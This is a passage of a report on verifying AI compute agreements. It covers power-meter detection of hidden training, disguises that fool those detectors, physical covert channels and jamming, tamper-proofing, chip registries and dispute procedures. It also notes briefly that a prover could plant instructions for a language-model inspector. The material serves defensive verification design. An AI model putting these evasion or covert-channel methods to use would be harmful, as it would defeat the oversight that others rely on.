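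The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation also comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless work. Hidden work that resembled a real language model would use about five times as much energy per operation. Counting only such work, and using a narrower range for the overhead, reduces the worst-case hidden share to 0.059. If that share held across 200,000 accelerators, the prover could still hide the work of 11,800, easily enough to count as large-scale. The real share might be higher, because the experiments used the chip's own energy counter, and an outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses.

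### Why training has a rhythm

The pattern of power use over time reveals more about the workload than the total does. In a large training run, all the accelerators calculate at once, then exchange their results and wait for the slowest. Power is high during the calculation and drops by about 30% during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no shared cycle, because servers constantly add new requests and drop finished ones, and processing new prompts causes bursts of power at irregular times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

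Suppose a cluster draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds while calculating, then 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds while exchanging results. A meter that takes ten readings a second records seven high values and three low ones in every cycle. A meter that averages over a full second records 91 megawatts every time, so its readings don't show the cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data, since companies keep facility-level measurements secret. The software tracks the rhythm even when it drifts, using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it detected only about a third of training runs. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is, and the team had to build the simulation's inference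 part itself without checking it against real measurements. Other periodic work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, could cause a false alarm.

### Recognising training on a single GPU

A sensor on a single GPU can detect a different sign of training, a brief dip in power draw at the end of each training step. The dip occurs during the *optimizer update*, which changes the model's weights, because memory speed limits this stage. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the GPU ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, including recordings of models that were new to it.

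GPUs also report their own power draw, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second. Software trained on one type of data-centre GPU was usually more than 90% accurate on another type. But the prover controls the software that reports these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the prover could replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this, which brings back the problem of needing a chip that both sides trust. An outside probe avoids that problem if the prover can't tamper with it.

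### Deliberate disguise

Both teams also tried to disguise training, and both found *diluted LoRA* the hardest case to detect. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so its updates are short, and dilution scatters them through long stretches of ordinary inference. In the H200 tests, an update took up only about 1% of a recording. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule specifically to detect the dip in power, which caught most of the cases they had missed.

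Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise a workload at the level of a whole facility. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each training step, which breaks up the workload's rhythm.

| Source of readings | Test | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probe on one H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
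| The GPU's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Simulated facility meter | five-minute stretches | at least 96% detected | 27% of stretches detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

The disguises on the H200 slowed training by 28% to 69%. Varying the work per step does not slow the hardware, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. In tests on a very small model, the most effective version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

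A large battery might be a better disguise. It could charge during each exchange and discharge during each calculation, so that a meter on the incoming supply would record a steady load. Data centres may install batteries anyway to protect the power grid, so one would not look suspicious. The verifier could respond by placing another meter between the battery and the accelerators.

The verifier could look for anything that differs from the declared work, rather than for training specifically. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one small model's permitted work on an H200 and had software flag anything unlike it. The software detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. Hidden work is harder to disguise under this approach because it has to resemble one particular job, but Kimpson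 did not test disguises designed to fool the software.

The main weakness is the reference recording, which has to come from the prover's own machines. In one test, the software set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed in 18 samples of training, the threshold rose so far that the software completely missed the best-hidden training run. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. Someone has to establish that the reference is genuine, as with a template in a warhead inspection.

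False alarms are another problem. The software raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted use, most of which was idle time. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would produce about 22,700 an hour.

### What the readings could give away

A spy could also use these signals. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from computers' physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active.

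A power meter also lets the verifier receive hidden messages. If the verifier had planted malicious software on the prover's servers, it could send ones and zeros by switching between heavy and light work. Even at one bit a second, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in little more than four minutes. The verifier's own devices in the building could do the same, so the verifier should not have direct access to power readings from the gateway or the audit room.

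One remedy is to reduce the resolution. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from 9.8 million to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The facility-level method of Kimpson and colleagues would need about 3.4 readings a second if a sharp filter first removed all faster changes. That filter could be a simple analog circuit that both sides inspect. But even this slow signal would show how long each training step takes, which depends on the model's size and the hardware. It would also still be fast enough to carry the stolen key.

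A meter shared by many machines hides the details of each, but it also hides cheating. If 200 of 200,000 accelerators were secretly training and their power swung by 30%, total power would change by only 0.03%.

The strongest protection is to keep the readings in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine them on site under the prover's supervision, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do with their own instruments. The separate computers in an audit room could also analyse the readings and release only a verdict. But planted software could trigger alarms on purpose, so the room's limit on unexplained faults would have to cover these alarms too.

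*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a locally run language model could compare the measurements with the programs and other details that the prover supplies, because a cheat may find it hard to keep several sources consistent. However, the prover could plant instructions to the model in those details, as it could with the inspector agents in the audit room. The paper also warns that a developer might be unwilling to reveal its real workload to clear up a false alarm. The audit room could settle such cases in private.

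### What sensors can show alone and with other evidence

On their own, power meters could show that supposedly idle machines were busy. They could also give good evidence of ordinary large-scale training in a data centre declared as inference-only. But they couldn't enforce a list of approved models, because a forbidden model with the same structure as an approved one would probably draw power in much the same way. Baker and colleagues treat sorting work into broad types, such as training and inference, as only a supplement to other evidence. Scher and Thiergart think such sorting would probably be difficult against a state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the prover's code and could record correctly labelled examples.

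Sensors are more useful for finding work that the prover never recorded. If a rack draws heavy power during an hour when its declared work is light, the verifier can challenge the records for that hour or order a memory wipe. Kimpson compares such a mismatch to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

Sensors also increase the number of accelerators a small covert project needs. With the slowdowns measured on the H200, a project that would otherwise need 200 would need about 280 to 650 to finish on time. Each extra accelerator would need a false record of its work, and the verifier's random checks might find one of them.

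## Enclosures, filters and jamming against hidden communication

The gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. If a server can also send data by radio, through its power cable or through the floor, the prover can run a forbidden model and collect the answers without falsifying any records, and every hash will still match. Cankaya and colleagues assume that data can leave only through the gateway and treat ensuring this as a separate problem.

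A *physical covert channel* carries information through a physical effect outside the monitored links, such as a radio wave or a vibration. MIRI examined these channels in its May 2026 study of side channels. The gateway handles timing channels inside permitted traffic. Normally, a computer's owner wants to prevent leaks, and a spy has to bring a receiver close. In a monitored data centre, the prover owns the computers and the building, so it can install both the transmitter and the receiver.

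### Why the target is not zero

The study aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second for each rack or group of racks. Suppose the prover wants to move a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, at 5 kilobits a second:

70 billion × 8 ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds ≈ 3.5 years

A few kilobits per second is also too little bandwidth to train one model synchronously across several groups of machines. MIRI considers it borderline useless for splitting up the work of answering prompts, especially if regular memory wipes interrupt that work.

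Cankaya and colleagues concede that blocking every bit is probably futile. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal that stops radio waves, and one experiment sent 40 bits a second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. Heat can also carry data. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos list an experiment in which two neighbouring computers exchanged 8 bits an hour by warming each other. MIRI's defences don't cover such channels because physical limits already keep them slow.

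### How noise limits a hidden signal

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any method can send information through a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. Real equipment transmits at a lower rate than C. Because no encoding can exceed C, the formula is useful against a state laboratory whose methods are secret.

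To hold C to 1% of B, the defender needs log₂(1 + SNR) = 0.01:

SNR = 2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007

The signal must be about 144 times weaker than the noise, or about 22 decibels below it (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten).

Holding a band of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit a second is much harder, because C is then only a millionth of B:

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

The signal must now be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it.

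For signals this weak, the formula simplifies to C ≈ 1.44 × B × SNR, so making the signal ten times weaker or the noise ten times stronger cuts the rate to a tenth. The prover gains almost nothing by spreading the same power over a wider band, because the receiver then picks up more noise too.

MIRI combines walls and filters that weaken a hidden signal, jammers that add noise, and sensors that detect strong signals. The prover has to transmit quietly to avoid the sensors. Suppose the sensors would detect any signal stronger than a thousandth of the jamming, and a metal sheet lets through only a thousandth of the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is then at most one in a million, so a 1-gigahertz band can carry at most about 1,440 bits a second.

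This calculation works for a receiver in a neighbouring rack, where the sheet blocks the signal and a separate jammer supplies the noise. It works less well for a receiver outside the whole enclosure, because the outer wall weakens the jamming as much as the signal and leaves their ratio unchanged. The wall then helps only by pushing the signal below the receiver's natural noise, which at room temperature is about 4 trillionths of a watt over 1 gigahertz. If the wall let through one ten-billionth of the signal's power, the sensors inside would have to detect any transmitter stronger than about 28 billionths of a watt to limit hidden communication to 1 kilobit a second.

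### The paths a signal could take

Most of the rates in the table come from MIRI's survey of published experiments. SecurityWeek reports the two power-line measurements, which researchers made by varying the workload of ordinary computers.

| Path | Measured rate, in bits a second | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 at very close range; 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete | metal enclosure and jamming |
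| Ultrasound in air | 800,000 over 0.7 metres; 180,000 over 6 metres | metal sheets, bends in air ducts, jamming |
| Vibration in solids | 17.4 million through 6 centimetres of steel | air gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 million through layers of steel and water | a break in the water column |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | none; MIRI estimates hundreds of thousands | grounding |
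| Power cables | 1,000 close to the computer; 10 at the building's service panel | filters and jamming |
| Stray optical fibre | none; MIRI expects millions | inspection, and control of all light that leaves |

These figures are hard to compare because the vibration record used purpose-built parts fixed to clean, flat steel, while the radio and power-line tests used only what was already in the computer. A hidden modem could send millions of bits a second over a power cable. At 17.4 million bits a second, sending out the 70-billion-parameter model would take nine hours.

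If time were short, MIRI would first deal with hidden communication by radio and through power cables. Neither needs hidden hardware, so inspectors might find nothing wrong with the machines. Ultrasonic communication would need a transmitter that has no legitimate use in an AI server.

### Enclosures and filters

MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell system, which hold 576 GPUs. Steel blocks radio waves very well. At 800 megahertz, the frequency of the memory chips in one of the radio tests, a wave loses about 9 decibels for every 7 thousandths of a millimetre of steel, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick would in theory weaken it by more than 1,200 decibels.

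In practice, the waves escape through gaps. Zhan and colleagues could pick up a usable signal about 3 metres from a computer in an ordinary metal case, and more than 8 metres away when glass replaced one metal panel. MIRI therefore proposes running cables, water and air through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and putting metal honeycomb over the vents. Inspectors could test the enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of its signal gets out.

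Some commercial enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification reduce radio waves by 100 decibels in tests. AI racks need far more cooling air, power and fibre than such enclosures normally admit, so MIRI does not count on matching that figure and relies on jamming to make up the difference. Baker and colleagues mention that blocking electromagnetic leaks might require a large metal cage, but do not work out a design.

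The metal also stops airborne ultrasound, which loses about 88 decibels at a single panel and another 15 to 25 at each right-angle bend. Vibrations need a solid path, so MIRI leaves air between the racks and puts them on vibration-absorbing mounts.

The cooling pipes are the remaining route for hidden signals. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. The gap interrupts sound travelling through the pipes, and inspectors could see any cable hidden in them. Electrically connecting the metal pipes and the water in the tank to the enclosure drains away electrical signals. The gap would also interrupt the pressure in the cooling loop, so the system would presumably need an extra pump.

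The strictest rule for optical fibre is that no light from the prover's equipment may leave the enclosure. The verifier would control a re-sending stage on every fibre, like the prover's stage on the hash link. A self-contained group of racks that only answers prompts would need a handful of these stages. Pretraining could need hundreds per group, which would cost up to several percent of the servers' price. A cheaper option is one sensor that switches at random between many fibres and checks for unusual wavelengths, though it would miss anything on the fibres it wasn't monitoring at the time.

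Power cables are more difficult because they have to carry a large current. A low-pass filter lets through the slow 60-hertz alternation of the supply and blocks faster signals. But if it blocks anything below about 600 hertz, it wastes a lot of power, and commercial filters typically leave a band of several kilohertz open. Suppose the open band is 10 kilohertz wide and the hidden signal is as strong as the noise:

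10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10,000 bits a second

MIRI counts 64 power cables for the eight racks, which together could carry 640,000 bits a second. If the signal were 100 times stronger than the noise, the total would be 4.3 million. Filters alone therefore miss the target by a factor of at least 100.

The verifier would also have to add noise in the open band. MIRI expects this to reduce the rate to tens of bits a second per cable. At 20 bits a second per cable, the signal would be about 29 decibels below the noise, and the 64 cables together could carry 1,280 bits a second, which is within the target.

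### Jamming that the verifier can subtract

Noise that hides a signal from the prover's receiver also hides it from the verifier's sensor. Military engineers avoid this problem with *look-through*, which lets a sensor measure signals that the jamming would otherwise hide.

The simplest version switches the jammer off for a moment without warning. If the hidden transmitter is a metre from the jammer and sensor, the silence takes about 3 nanoseconds to reach it by radio. The transmitter can't react until then, and its last signal takes another 3 nanoseconds to reach the sensor. So the sensor has 6 or 7 nanoseconds to detect the transmitter before its signal can stop. But an echo of the jamming from a metal wall 3 metres away arrives after 20 nanoseconds, so the sensor may still be receiving jamming for that whole time. Sound is almost a million times slower, which gives the sensor about 6 milliseconds,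 so this method suits ultrasound better than radio.

In the other version, the jammer runs continuously. The verifier generates the noise from a secret random number, the seed, and gives the same seed to its sensor. The sensor recreates the noise, estimates how the path has delayed and weakened it, and subtracts it from what the antenna receives, leaving any hidden signal. The prover's receiver can't subtract the noise without the seed.

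MIRI bases its confidence in this method on a measured reduction of 39 decibels, which leaves about one part in 8,000 of the jamming. Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues (2023) measured that reduction in *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming*, using ordinary programmable radios about half a metre apart. In one example, the signal was 28 decibels weaker than the jamming before subtraction and 11 decibels stronger than what remained afterward. Perfect subtraction would have made it 16 decibels stronger.

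However, the test conditions were favorable. The test took place in a chamber built to absorb echoes, whereas a metal enclosure full of racks would produce many. The receiver also had the exact start time of the noise, and the jamming was only 4 megahertz wide, 1/250 of the 1-gigahertz band in the earlier calculation.

Even 39 decibels would not be enough. The sensor might miss a signal as strong as the leftover noise, and such a signal could carry about 180,000 bits a second in a 1-gigahertz band. The other 23 decibels would have to come from metal between the racks, or from sensors that average over longer periods to find weaker signals.

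A strong hidden signal also makes the subtraction less accurate. In *Decision Feedback-Aided Known-Interference Cancellation*, Pärlin, Byman and colleagues (2025) found that when a signal was 50 decibels above the receiver's own noise, the jamming left after subtraction was at least 20 decibels above that noise. They reduced this to 8 decibels or less by alternately estimating the signal and the jamming. Their method requires the signal's format, which the verifier wouldn't know for a secret transmitter. This limitation matters little, because a signal strong enough to spoil the subtraction would be easy to detect.

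Subtracting the jamming signal works better if one device both jams and listens, since it has a direct copy of what it sends. Chen, Baraani Dastjerdi and colleagues (2018), in *Open-Access Full-Duplex Wireless in the ORBIT Testbed*, removed 85 to 90 decibels of a radio's own signal, using a circuit that covers 5 megahertz. Marin, Turunen and colleagues, in *Self-interference Cancelation Performance in Full-Duplex Jamming and Spectrum Monitoring*, tested an anti-drone jammer on an 80-megahertz band. They typically removed about 40 decibels with analog hardware and another 20 with software. Two signals from other users became clearly visible only after the software stage. At high power, though, more of the jamming remained and could hide weak signals.

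Zhan and colleagues warn that their receiver's processing spreads ordinary random noise over a wide range and so weakens it, and they recommend noise that imitates the memory clock's own pattern instead. A prover might not need the seed if it could pick up a cleaner copy of the jamming near its source and subtract it. Several jammers in different places would make this harder.

The prover also faces a risk, because the sensors are antennas built by a rival and placed beside the machines that hold the prover's secrets. Cankaya would let the sensors send the verifier only an alarm. But the jammer is also a transmitter, and noise made from a secret seed can't be told apart from an encrypted message. The verifier can't publish the seed later to prove that the jammer sent only noise, because a hidden receiver that had recorded everything could then subtract the noise. The prover could insist that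 the jammer have no connection to the antennas, but that would rule out devices that combine the two, which are best at subtracting the noise. The prover therefore also depends on the enclosure to keep the jammer's signal inside.

MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that a prover that rehearsed on a replica would not know how quiet it had to be. But Cankaya wants both sides to check that the sensors behave as specified, and a thorough check would probably reveal how sensitive they are.

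### What the defences would cost

MIRI estimates that the materials for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. For 200,000 GPUs, or about 350 groups of eight racks, the materials would cost between $12 million and $52 million.

The steel for one enclosure costs less than $450. Power filters are probably the largest expense, followed perhaps by the electronics for jamming and monitoring. The cost estimate has a wide range because manufacturers make most high-security filters to order and by hand. For the low end, MIRI added up the cost of a filter's parts and doubled it to allow for assembly and testing.

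All these figures come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. They assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide and leave out the cost of the guards and inspectors the design depends on. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Even if MIRI's estimate were ten times too low, these defences would cost 1% to 5% of that price, so cost alone is unlikely to rule them out.

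It is much less certain whether these measures work. Cankaya lists filters, enclosures and look-through jamming as open engineering problems, and asks whether a team of testers could run hidden work on a monitored machine and get the results out. He thinks a first test of the jamming would be easy because it needs little more than household electronics.

### Small leaks that could still matter

The 3.5 years in MIRI's example assume a single leak. If all 350 groups in a large data centre leaked 5 kilobits a second, the total would be about 1.75 million bits a second, and the same model could leak in less than four days. The prover would need hundreds of working covert channels, any of which could expose it, and would still have to get the data out of the building. Even so, an agreement would need a limit for the whole site as well as for each group of racks.

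Short answers are a bigger problem, just as they are at the gateway. At 16 bits per token, a channel of 1 kilobit a second could carry 5.4 million tokens of text a day. That is only about 3% of what one GPU could produce at the 2,000 tokens a second used earlier, so it would not support a secret commercial service. But it could send a 5,000-token research report in 80 seconds. Even the heat channel, at 8 bits an hour, could carry about 70,000 bits in a year, almost enough for one such report.

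Tighter rate limits therefore can't stop a covert research project, which might spend months testing weapon designs or a new training method and then send out a page of results. Instructions going in could be just as short. Cankaya and colleagues also see this combination of hidden computing and tiny signals as the main remaining risk, and say it calls for separate checks on how the machines are used. Replays, memory wipes and power measurements could contribute to those checks.

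### The audit room's stricter limit

The prover tries to get information out of the server hall, and the verifier out of the audit room. A leak of 5 kilobits a second from the audit room would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second.

The kilobit target is far too loose by Cankaya's standard for the room, under which even fewer than ten bits could matter. Five kilobits a second is about 16 billion times as much as ten bits a year. In a 1-gigahertz band, a limit of ten bits a year would require the signal to be about 157 decibels below the noise, compared with 62 decibels for the kilobit target.

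The slow channels that MIRI ignores in the server hall would also become dangerous. A magnetic channel running at the experiment's 40 bits a second would leak the key in 6.4 seconds, despite the metal cage. The heat channel would use up a ten-bit allowance in 75 minutes.

The audit room is much easier to protect than a whole data centre. It may hold only three racks, so the prover can use handmade filters and heavy enclosures that would be impractical at a larger scale. Governments developed that equipment to keep secrets inside a room, which is also the prover's aim. The prover also controls the surrounding building and can leave a wide, guarded space around the room. Magnetic and heat signals fade quickly with distance, so they are of little use to the verifier unless it has a receiver close by. The prover should therefore keep the verifier's other equipment, including the gateway and the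 sensors from the server hall, well away from the room.

The verifier needs protection from incoming signals. Its replays work only if the untrusted accelerators don't have the recorded answer, which the prover could try to send them from outside. The hash of an activation tensor is only 256 bits, so even a very slow channel would be enough to send it.

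## Guards, installation and disputes

The verifier owns the gateway's hash processor, a random number generator, a timing device and the cluster in the audit room, but these machines run in the prover's building, possibly for years. The designs work only if nobody has opened or swapped them. Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will guarantee this against a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever, so his system also needs cameras, sensors or guards to watch the hardware.

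### Guarding a device in a rival's building

The most valuable thing inside a monitoring device is its signing key, which lets the verifier's staff at home confirm that a hash came from the device. A prover that extracted the key could disconnect the device, make up a day of harmless traffic, and sign the hashes of that traffic itself. The made-up answers would pass every replay if the prover had computed them with an approved model on some of its machines, and its other machines could meanwhile do forbidden work.

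The device should keep its key in memory that goes blank without power, and cut the power if a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. It also needs a battery, so that an ordinary power cut doesn't erase the key. Someone who stole the key could forge new hashes until somebody replaced the device, but couldn't alter earlier ones, because the verifier already holds them. If the verifier used several devices from separate supply chains, as Cankaya recommends, the prover would have to steal all their keys without setting off any of the sensors.

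Guards can see whether anyone approaches a device, but they can't detect a change made at the factory. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week each, and each side would probably want its own guard there. The prover also has to worry about spies among the verifier's guards and inspectors. Cankaya suggests the prover could insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

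Cameras are cheaper, but a camera is another digital device that one side has to trust. The prover could feed old footage to the verifier, and the verifier could use a camera it supplied to spy on the room. The parties could point cameras only at the sealed cases and treat the pictures like network traffic, so that only hashes leave the building. Software in the audit room would have to check every picture, because 100 random pictures from a day would have only a 50% chance of showing a ten-minute attack.

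A tamper-evident seal has a random feature that is hard to copy, such as a pattern of glitter in lacquer. Inspectors photograph the seal when they close the case and compare it with the photograph on their next visit. If they come once a month, a prover who breaks the seal just after a visit has almost a month before they notice. A *physically unclonable function* can respond to tampering at once. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations, for example in a foil wrapped around the circuit, so drilling through the foil destroys the key.

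Inspectors can also take apart randomly chosen devices. Suppose the prover has tampered with five of the 150 hashing circuits at a large data centre. Inspectors who dismantle ten have about a 30% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance they would have to dismantle 67, almost half. Random teardown works much better against a factory that has put the same Trojan into every circuit, as long as the examiners can recognise it. The teardown would have to take place inside the data centre, because the prover won't release a circuit that has processed its confidential traffic.

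### Installation and repairs

Cankaya describes a system that is already running and leaves its secure installation out of scope, though he says a complete design must secure every stage of the equipment's life.

The two sides would probably argue about what inspectors may see. Inspectors have to follow every cable that leaves the monitored area to make sure that no fibre bypasses the gateway. In doing so, a rival's inspectors would also see how many accelerators the prover has and how it connects and cools them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict through *managed access*. A country facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and ask the inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random to inspect.

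Covers and blank screens would work in a data centre too, but inspecting a random selection of rooms is risky when a single hidden fibre is enough to defeat the gateway. If inspectors looked at ten rooms out of 40, they would have a one in four chance of entering the room with the fibre. They would need to see all the cable routes, though they could inspect a sample of the servers.

Inspection is easiest before a data centre opens, while its machines hold no secrets. At a working site, the prover could shut down one section at a time, remove its data, let the inspectors in, and reload the models after the inspectors had closed the perimeter. The prover also has reason to inspect the verifier's devices. If the verifier delivered more than were needed, the prover could pick a few at random and dismantle them, as the CIVET team proposed for warhead inspections.

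Repairs would keep reopening the perimeter. At the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If a quarter of them needed a technician, there would be 24 visits a day, each a chance to bring in a radio or a hidden drive. The prover could instead leave broken machines alone until a supervised weekly visit. By then 168 servers would be down, and if each held eight GPUs, 0.7% of the cluster would be idle. That is a small loss, but a failure in the cooling or the main network would have to be fixed sooner.

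If one of the verifier's devices fails, the link should shut down. Otherwise the prover could gain unmonitored hours by causing failures. A 256-GPU unit that earns $100,000 a day would lose $200,000 if the verifier's technician took two days to arrive, so both sides would want sealed spares on site.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that none of this helps if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The reader argued that the two sides need, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya agrees that this problem is very important and comes before his own, but he treats it as separate and considers its solutions more political than technical.

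An engineer can reasonably treat the two problems separately, but an agreement would have to solve both. Suppose a country has ten million accelerators and the verifier can account for 99.9% of them. The missing 10,000 would be 50 times the 200 that could be used to cheat undetected in a cluster of 200,000 where the verifier had limited violations to 0.1%. They would also not be subject to wipes, replays or jamming. Satellites might not find them if the prover spread them out. One site with 2,000 accelerators would need only 28 racks of 72 and perhaps 3 or 4 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

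Most proposals start with a register of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of AI training runs, with members tracking AI chips to check compliance. Plan A, another proposed deal between the two countries, would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and submit to inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Plan A would eventually let either country halt the chips remotely, which again requires a chip that both sides trust.

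Inspectors could check a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If they chose 3,000 chips and found them all, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the registered chips (10,000 out of ten million) were missing. This check would miss chips that were never registered, so someone would also have to count production at the factories. That is feasible while only a few factories can make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this period may be ending.

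American export controls have shown how hard it is to trace chips after a sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes large-scale smuggling. One suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police. By November 2026 the Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation, which was still going on. American investigators could get records from the seller and help from the local police, but they could expect neither if the suspect were a rival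 government using chips from its own factories.

Verifying a chip's location does not identify its user, because customers can rent it from another country. On 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. An agreement between rivals would need a similar requirement for computing that the prover rents abroad.

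*Location verification* would show roughly where a chip is. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so an answer within one millisecond shows that the key is no more than 100 kilometres away. If the key were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A late answer doesn't prove that the key is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays.

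The test locates the chip's key, which may no longer be in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it. A small device in Malaysia holding the key could then answer the test in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each GPU by its own hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Telling GPUs apart would be harder in a large fleet. A fleet of 200,000 chips contains about 20 billion possible pairs, so if the method confused one pair in a million, the owner could find about 20,000 pairs of lookalikes to use as decoys.

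Intelligence agencies can search for sites without help from the chips. Ansari mentions infrared images, which can show the heat of an undeclared data centre, and estimates based on energy use. Human sources may be better at finding small sites. If a secret project employed 500 people and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. If the state chose its staff carefully enough to reduce each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 22%. Whistleblowers therefore need a safe way to contact the other side and some reason to expect protection, which no device can provide.

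### Cheating, fault or software error

Even at a declared site, a failed check doesn't come with an explanation. Suppose the audit room examines 10,000 records a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a technical problem:

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 false alarm a day

On average, 37% of days would have no alarms and 26% would have two or more. A government that treated each alarm as a violation would accuse an honest rival hundreds of times a year. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

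The total number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. Suppose the prover falsifies 0.01% of its records, which adds about one alarm a day. After 30 days there would be about 60 alarms, while an honest prover would rarely cause more than about 41. The verifier would know that something had changed, but not which alarms came from false records. If the prover falsified only 0.001%, there would be one extra alarm every ten days, and the verifier would need more than a year to notice the increase.

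This comparison depends on knowing the normal fault rate. A prover could cause extra faults while the two sides were measuring that rate, then replace them with the same number of cheating attempts, so the total wouldn't rise. Cankaya wants tests before deployment to find the typical false alarms and their causes. Those tests would be more convincing if both sides helped run the system being tested.

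The pattern of failures also gives some clues about their cause, though a clever cheat would try to imitate the pattern of an innocent fault. A bad chip would cause repeated errors on one server, while a bug in the replay software might affect every record of a certain type after an update. Cosmic rays would cause isolated errors anywhere.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a staged investigation in which the prover discloses more at each step. He leaves the steps themselves open, partly because he considers them political. The designs in the earlier sections suggest a possible order:

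| Step | What it can establish | What the prover has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the audit on other machines in the room | whether the fault was in the audit itself | nothing new |
| Continue the replay from the first wrong token | whether the rest of the answer fits the declared model | nothing new |
| Audit other records from the same server and period | whether the error is isolated | more records, but only inside the audit room |
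| Test the server under supervision | whether its hardware is faulty | the machine and its repair history |
| Refer the case to a joint commission | whether both governments accept an explanation | whatever they negotiate |

As an example of the second step, suppose token 40 of a 500-token answer is wrong. The auditors put the recorded token into the replay and continue from there. If the remaining 460 tokens match exactly, the answer almost certainly didn't come from a different model. A single flipped bit could have caused the error, but the prover might also have changed the token on purpose to send a signal.

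Cankaya hopes that such a procedure will always end by attributing the failure to either technical error or malice. That is probably unrealistic, since a cosmic ray can cause a failure without leaving evidence. The parties would need a category for unexplained failures and a limit on how many they will tolerate, like the fault budget in the audit room. They would also have to prevent the verifier from causing failures as a way to see more of the prover's records and machines.

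### What arms control can offer

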